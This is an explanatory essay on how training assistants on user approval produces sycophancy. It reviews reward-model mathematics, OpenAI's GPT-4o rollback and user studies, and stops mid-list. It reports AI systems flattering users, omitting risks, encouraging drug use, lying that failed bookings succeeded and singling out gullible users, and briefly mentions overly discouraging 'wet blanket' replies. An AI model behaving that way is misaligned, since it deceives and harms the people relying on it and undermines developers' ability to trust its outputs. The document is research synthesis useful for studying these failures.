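# Training AI Assistants for User Approval: Manipulation, Responsibility and Design Duties

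## Approval training, manipulation and the parties involved

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The companies that build assistants train them partly on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more common. Approval is convenient to train on because most people can recognise a helpful answer far more easily than they can define one. But people also tend to like agreement and praise, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them. Someone who acts on the flattery may lose money or suffer worse harm. This raises questions about whether the flattery was manipulation, who is responsible for the harm, and what an assistant's makers owe the people who rely on it.

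### How assistants learn from approval

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. It first trains the model on examples of good answers written by people and by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, some for whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the company's written rules, and another for whether users like it.

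Approval training means training an assistant to give answers that people, or a model predicting people's judgments, rate highly. OpenAI describes it as one of several training signals, so how much approval shapes an assistant depends on the weight the developer gives each signal.

The judgments come from people in quite different positions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of them. In one, from the AI company Anthropic, paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. In another, visitors to the open website Chatbot Arena voted between answers that usually came from two different models. The third used annotators in five countries to capture a wider range of values. In all three, raters favoured the more validating answer only modestly, and often favoured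 it most when the user deserved agreement.

Products also collect ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Because human judgments are slow and expensive to gather, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score large numbers of answers that no person has read. Developers can also have a language model grade answers against a written rubric, but in an experiment on a small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics stressing values such as supportiveness could slightly raise the rate of undeserved agreement.

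Raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, long before anyone could know how the advice turned out. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, attributes much of the problem to this timing. Answers that echo a user's beliefs or encourage a risky step tend to score well in the short term. Approval training may not be the only source of this behavior, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of flattery in models that had received no training on human feedback, a result that did not hold for OpenAI's untuned models.

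### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts warrant. Confirming a correct sum, for example, is not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement "when the context calls for correction, qualification, or resistance". To grade an answer, they first classify the user's claim as well supported, refuted, disputed among experts, a matter of faith or values, or a private experience that no outsider can check. They then rate the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

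Omission is a separate point on that scale, one step from neutral toward agreement. An answer that leaves out a concern the user needed to hear can therefore be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives a short history of how the concept of sycophancy has widened. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra used "sycophants" for systems that would do whatever made people happy in the short term, regardless of later consequences. Empirical researchers then applied the word to a narrower tendency that was easier to measure, in which models repeat a user's preferred answer or favour the user's beliefs over the truth. Cheng and colleagues later extended it to social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", roughly the self-image that a person wants others to respect. The extension matters for advice because an answer can avoid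 mentioning the obvious weaknesses of a business plan or a decision to leave a marriage, even though nobody can look up whether either is "correct".

According to *Position*, a model whose training rewards affirmation comes to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing. Warmth itself is not the problem, since a model can say both "You have clearly put a lot of work into this" and "the rent will sink it". The word "sycophancy" describes a pattern of behaviour, whatever the motive. A human flatterer normally wants something from the person he flatters, but a model can show the same pattern whether or not it makes sense to say that it wants anything.

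### Developer, deployer and user

Any conversation with an assistant involves at least three roles. The developer trains the model. The deployer offers it to users in a product, adding its own instructions, settings or further training. The user talks to the assistant and may act on what it says. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

The companies' own terms differ, which often causes confusion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on those models, that is, a deployer. Anthropic calls the same party an "operator".

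OpenAI ranks its own instructions to the model above the deployer's, and the deployer's above the user's. Users typically see only the conversation and may not know that the deployer has given any instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that users' goals may not match the deployer's.

A developer's published rules can limit a deployer's power over the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant's default tone and style can shift with context and hints, but its truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. Under these rules, a deployer who asks for a cheerful assistant has not asked it to withhold bad news. The *Model Spec* also tells the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than simply praise the user. It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a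 lie by omission. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully live up to the document, and other developers might not have such rules.

People outside the conversation can also be affected. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish the people the assistant acts for from those whose interests it should only take into account, such as third parties. They also deny that being helpful means pleasing the user, and say the assistant should consider the user's long-term interests as well as the immediate request.

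### Ordinary manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) begins with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Reasoning with her has not worked, and he is unwilling to use force. He might instead charm her, emphasize the advantages of his option and downplay its drawbacks, make her feel guilty, nag her, or wear away her trust in her own judgment until she relies on his. These tactics are common, and most people would call at least some of them manipulation.

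The story suggests a rough definition of manipulation as influence on a person that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. The definition is only rough because a good deal of influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion seems innocent. A candidate who dresses well for an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of how she will work, but few people would call this manipulation.

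Philosophers who write about free will also use "manipulation" for something far more drastic. They imagine a neuroscientist or a supernatural being who reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. Noggle calls this "global" manipulation, to separate it from the ordinary kind. Many people think the victim would not be acting freely. Some philosophers then argue that a person in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix everything that happens, would be no freer than the victim.

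Unlike a reprogrammed victim, a person who receives a flattering answer keeps her values, her memories and her ability to reason, and she can close the app and ask an accountant. The common view that reprogrammed victims are not responsible for what they do therefore doesn't automatically apply to flattered users. Ordinary manipulation might partly reduce responsibility, or it might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explored the connection.

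Noggle separates two questions about ordinary manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what sets them apart. Philosophers' answers include that manipulation is hidden, that it interferes with reason, that it works by trickery or pressure, and that it shows a certain carelessness about the target's reasons. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

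Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every circumstance. Noggle recasts Tonya as a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving as the interrogator who manipulates her into revealing its location. Most people would excuse him. One response is that manipulation is always wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but some settings remove the presumption, so a magician's or a footballer's misdirection needs no excuse. Theorists also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Some point to the harm done, others to the loss of autonomy, and others to the insult of operating a person like a device.

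*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) reports an objection by the philosopher Allen Wood to defining manipulation as wrongful influence. People call things such as social media platforms manipulative to explain what is wrong with them. If the word already meant "wrongful", this would explain very little. Wood also describes a politician who quiets a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and who may earn applause for it.

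The two answers still constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and thinks manipulation is always wrong, must also condemn the well-dressed candidate. Manipulation may not have a precise definition. Jongepier and Klenk allow that it could be like a mountain, with clear cases but no exact boundary. Geologists can study mountains without one, and the same would be true of manipulation.

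### The restaurant case

Suppose Dana wants to open a restaurant. She pastes her plan into a small-business app with a built-in assistant and asks whether it is sound. The plan is obviously flawed because it covers the rent only if every table fills twice a night from the opening week, and it sets aside no money for slower months. The assistant praises the concept, the menu and her preparation and calls the plan strong, but it doesn't mention the flaw. The model was able to identify the flaw, since it would have listed it first if a stranger had pasted in the same plan and asked for its weak points.

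Dana opens the restaurant and loses her savings. Her brother, who has never used the app, loses money he lent her because she assured him the plan was sound.

The developer had trained the model partly on user ratings. The deployer, the firm that sells the app, had told the assistant to "be encouraging" in an instruction that Dana never saw.

The developer's conduct can vary while everything on Dana's screen stays the same. In the *planned* version, the developer rewarded praise to keep users coming back. In the *known* version, it had no such aim, but its tests showed that the model flattered people and it released the model anyway. In the *unchecked* version, it never tested for flattery. In the *checked* version, it tested for flattery and reduced it, but Dana happened to get some of what remained.

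Dana reads the same words in all four versions, so an account of manipulation based only on the effect on her must treat them alike, while one based on the aims or care of whoever influences her can distinguish them.

ChatGPT's users disagree about which version is closest to reality. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) draws on discussions in which some people described sycophancy as a by-product of training, others saw a deliberate business decision to keep subscribers, and some blamed the users themselves. A company's conduct can also fall between versions. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before a 2025 update that it withdrew within days. The lack of a test resembles the unchecked version, but OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off.

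The identification question is whether anyone manipulated Dana. If someone did, the evaluation question is whether it was wrong. These questions are harder to answer here because the manipulator could be the developer, the deployer or the assistant, or there may have been no manipulator.

If someone did manipulate Dana, does responsibility for the losses shift away from her, and if so, to whom? She has two roles, because she received bad advice and then vouched for it when she passed it on to her brother. Moral responsibility (who deserves blame) can also differ from liability (who should bear the cost). A parent may rightly pay for a window that their small child broke, even if the parent deserves no blame.

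The answers about manipulation and responsibility are relevant to what the developer and the deployer should have done, but they do not settle it. For example, a duty to test for flattery might be justified solely by the foreseeable harm of bad advice, in which case it would hold even if nobody had manipulated Dana.

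## How rewarding approval teaches an assistant to flatter

Approval training usually fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the assistant to score well on that model. The mathematics of these two steps explains how a fairly mild preference for flattery among raters can produce a strong habit of flattery in the assistant.

### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose raters see two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and pick the one they prefer. Raters disagree with each other, so the developer wants a score that predicts how often a would win. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and sets

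chance that a beats b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-reward answer a chance of about 62%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The adjustment doesn't depend on why raters liked an answer, so if they tend to choose answers that contain praise, the model learns to reward praise just as it learns to reward accuracy.

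In the second step, the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards. Chasing reward alone would be risky, because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it was fitted on. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training looks for the assistant with the highest value of

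average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets how much the distance matters, so the reward matters more when β is small. The exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

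Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to train an assistant without a separate reward model. Their method adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, but it has the same optimum, so the assistant would learn the same tendency to flatter.

### A worked example

Suppose each answer to a business plan as obviously flawed as Dana's is either flattering, meaning it praises the plan and omits the flaw, or candid, meaning it points out the flaw. Suppose also that the starting model flatters 30% of the time, and that raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the flattering one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. Let β be 0.25.

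The odds of a flattering answer over a candid one then grow by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. They started at 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43, so they rise to about 3.2, which is a probability of 76%.

Training stops at 76% because of the penalty. Going from 30% to 76% raises the average reward by 0.23 and the penalty by 0.11, a net gain of 0.12. Going from 30% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.35 but the penalty by 0.30, a net gain of only 0.05.

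So the assistant flatters more often than raters preferred flattery, though nobody asked for that. If 62% of raters had preferred the candid answer instead, flattery would have fallen to about 5%. How far flattery rises depends heavily on β. It would reach only 41% with β at 1, but 98% with β at 0.1.

The starting rate also matters, because training multiplies the flattery a model already produces. In the example, a model that flattered 1% of the time would end up at only 7%, and one that never flattered would stay at zero.

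Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Comparing averages is not enough to predict the effect of heavy pressure, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can change it.

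They then checked whether real reward models have such a gap. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but training on them would still teach an assistant to give in on a large minority of questions.

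### What the example leaves out

The example has only one reward, while real developers combine several. Suppose a second reward, for accuracy, is worth 0.6 to the candid answer. It outweighs the raters' 0.5, and flattery falls from 30% to 22%. If the developer then halves the weight of the accuracy reward, flattery rises to 49%. An assistant can therefore become more flattering without any change in the raters' preferences, because a reward that restrained it has become weaker.

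The 62% figure also depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters preferred the more validating answer with how often they preferred the less validating one. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, who simply vote for the answer they like, preferred the more validating answer more often, by 23 percentage points. Raters in the five-country collection preferred it less often, by 2 points. The two groups saw different conversations, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference. Still, a developer who tells raters to check for missing risks could get quite different rewards from one who asks which answer they prefer.

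Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistake. They have not tested this, but a thumbs-up button collects ratings from the same person who wrote the prompt. In the restaurant case, Dana would rate the answer.

The formula describes the result of perfect training on unlimited data. Real reward models learn from limited comparisons, and real training only approximates the optimum. The example shows in which direction rewarding approval shifts an assistant's behavior and how that shift can grow, but one can't use it to predict how much a particular product will flatter.

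### Learning which users to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' ratings can produce targeted manipulation and deception, which are worse than general flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, played by language models, who rated each conversation good or bad. They then trained the model on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, not a comparison between two. They repeated this cycle several times.

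The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded the model for supporting it. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and they gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked politically loaded questions.

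Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and left out the dangers of actions users were considering. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful answers good ratings, while the other users rated such answers badly. Each user had a short background description, and the gameable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when no user was described as gullible.

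The reward formula helps to explain why averaging over users doesn't cancel out the influence of such a small minority. Training adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about herself. Reward is therefore highest when the model treats the two groups differently. Paid raters are less exposed to this, because the prompt usually contains no information about the person who will rate the answer.

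Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined even when such data made up three quarters of the total. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting, and in the booking setting it backfired. The model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

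Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting continued.

The study's obvious weakness is that all its users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They also used small models, although they saw similar results in a second model family with up to 27 billion parameters. The results don't show how often commercial assistants single people out. But the argument requires only that a few real users reward answers that harm them, which is quite plausible.

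### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. In it, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second account, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is much like halving the accuracy signal in the worked example.

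Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers, and later said this was "the wrong call".

User approval thus counted twice, as a reward in training and as a reason for release. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching flattery, because people who enjoy it will say they like the model.

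OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The episode is suggestive but not conclusive evidence about approval training. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new signal. It called its explanation an early assessment and said the memory feature could also make sycophancy worse in some cases.

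### Where flattery enters training

Two studies from late 2026 question how much people's preferences are to blame. The more direct challenge is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which examines three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their developers have released a copy from each stage of training, so the researchers could measure sycophancy before and after the preference stage, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

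Just before preference training, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The table shows how the sycophancy scores from Yang and colleagues changed between the end of fine-tuning and the end of preference training. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
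| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by about four percentage points on average, and three of those four cases were in the same model. By the end of fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training.

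The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly different training examples evoked it. Fine-tuning examples evoked it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the four datasets that evoked it most strongly came from fine-tuning.

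This is good evidence that a model can be thoroughly sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. It is consistent with the reward formula, which can only multiply an existing tendency. Some scores were so high after fine-tuning that they had little room to rise. But that can't be the whole explanation, because scores had plenty of room to rise in the test with user objections, and two of the three models improved instead. In those two cases, preference training seems to have favoured standing firm.

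This evidence does not rule out approval training as a cause of flattery, for two reasons. First, larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. They may have passed on habits learned from human approval, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence. Second, the three models learned from stored pairs of answers, so their results are of little use for judging the kind of signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o, which came from users rating their own conversations.

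In the other study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human judgments and found that raters only modestly favoured validation. Raters chose the more validating of two answers about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

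A weak preference can still have a large effect. If 59% of raters had preferred flattery in the worked example, flattery would still have risen from 30% to 65%. The comparison is loose because the 59% includes many cases where the user deserved agreement, but the researchers note that a model could learn the wrong lesson from such cases. If most users in the data are right, a model rewarded for agreeing with them may also agree with users who are wrong.

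The researchers did not train any models on the human judgments, so they could not test this directly. In their rubric experiment, inappropriate agreement after 1,000 training steps was 39.9% when the rubric stressed a value such as supportiveness and 36.9% when it stressed the opposite, a difference that had grown steadily from almost nothing. But they had picked values that were likely to produce this difference, and when they picked values at random, the effect went in both directions.

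In these studies, rewarding approval can amplify flattery, sometimes severely, but how much depends on the earlier training data, the instructions to raters and the weight of the other rewards, all of which the developer chooses. On the question of responsibility, Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that developers' decisions about training data may matter more than human preferences. The developer of Dana's assistant therefore can't explain its praise just by pointing to the raters.

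### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without rewarding approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language but supposedly the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

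The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to almost 12 when the user expressed sadness.

Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers, accuracy stayed roughly the same or improved, so retraining itself was not the cause either. The most likely explanation is that warmth and avoiding disagreement go together in human writing, so a model that learns one tends to pick up the other.

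Instructions can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher simply told two of the models to be warm. Their accuracy also fell, though by less and not as consistently. So the deployer in the restaurant case may have made matters worse by telling the assistant to "be encouraging", even if it only wanted a friendlier tone.

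### Measuring sycophancy in current models

Researchers measure sycophancy in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five approaches in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Some researchers give the user an identity and check whether the model's answers shift to match it. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, put misleading words in the question, or show an image with a false description of it. The fifth approach is to have another language model judge the answers.

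Batzner and colleagues' main complaint is that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers, even though sycophancy is supposed to be a way of pleasing someone. A model that abandons a correct answer may in effect be flattering the user, or it may just be easily confused. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that don't involve human perception.

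The complaint is weaker if sycophancy means agreeing more than the facts warrant, since researchers can check that without asking anyone how the answer felt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took this approach, and their automated grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 answers. But the labellers were three of the researchers, so the 92% doesn't measure whether a user like Dana would recognise the same answers as flattery. That matters for any account of manipulation that depends on what the target notices.

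The same researchers tested 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers had almost eliminated the problem on this test. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed very open to it.

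All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the message. The increase averaged 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

The newest models in that comparison included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models, and the scores may not apply to those. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6 in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Such an assistant might have told Dana about the rent, but might also have talked her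 out of a restaurant that only needed a better budget.

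## How flattering answers change users' judgment

Dana lost her savings because she believed the assistant's praise and acted on it. Several experiments from 2026 address how often flattery has such an effect. Most concern quarrels, personal advice or political opinions, so they apply to a business decision only by analogy.

### How often models take the user's side

The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed an action a user had taken or was considering. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.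 They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one of the exchanges. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

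In the paper's headline result, AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests. But the rates leave out answers that took no clear side, and the median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

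In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (*Science*, July 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the experimental results of Cheng and colleagues' study but questions its human baselines. Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert replies may not reflect ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the matter, and paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether a user's friends would differ from the models more or less than these judges did.

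Meng's objection weakens the comparison between models and people, but not the experiments, which compare one group of users with another. The objection also matters less if sycophancy means agreeing more than the facts warrant, since a friend who praised Dana's plan would also have been wrong about the rent.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then registered their analysis plans and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged their side to be wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either flattered them or did not.

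The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the others on seven-point scales, with the relative change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
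| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. These effects were measured with ratings of beliefs and intentions, but participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had not been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had.

A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, although they trusted a supposed human more than an AI. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought its source was objective, and participants often described the flattering models as "fair" or "honest".

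Participants rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the answers that made participants less willing to apologise.

### Added confidence or missing doubt

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Participants received either approval or disapproval, so the gap between the groups could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

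Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Both assistants used GPT-4o, with a second pass to remove any validating language from the neutral one's answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a longer study by the same team, flattered participants were more certain of their views than participants whose assistant challenged them, but no more certain than those with a neutral assistant.

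In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini, which was told to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, or given no special instructions. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. But people who talked to the objective assistant were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the uninstructed one. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying, although it was the most accurate when users pressed it to accept wrong answers. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small effects on opinion.

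In another experiment, Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured people's confidence on a problem with a known answer. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess, received another example, and repeated this. A chatbot that goes along with that guess might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't expose the mistake.

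Among participants using ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The task was abstract, and participants had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths can't tell how much approval training influenced the chatbot's choice of examples, since a model may simply interpret a request for help as a request for confirmation.

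In these studies, a flattering assistant preserves users' confidence more than it creates it. Dana may have been nearly certain about her restaurant before she opened the app, in which case the praise added little to her confidence. But if a candid answer about the rent would have made her hesitate, the praise could still have determined what she did.

### Several weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few long experiments, randomly assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Participants with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable decision, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

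People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family. The flattering assistant narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Flattered participants also reported stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70). These effects are small, and the researchers found no significant difference in intellectual humility, time spent with other people, or how favourably participants compared themselves with the average person.

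*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an earlier four-week study by Fang and colleagues. They found no significant effect from the kind of chatbot use they assigned to participants, but those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this is weak evidence that the use caused the loneliness. None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens over years.

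### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

Long conversations might matter more than single answers if each answer affects what the user says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this feedback. The user in the model is an ideal reasoner, who revises her confidence exactly as probability theory requires. She starts out undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In Dana's case, these could be that the plan is flawed and that it is sound. Each round of conversation has four steps:

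1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that the plan is sound, she says so 70% of the time.
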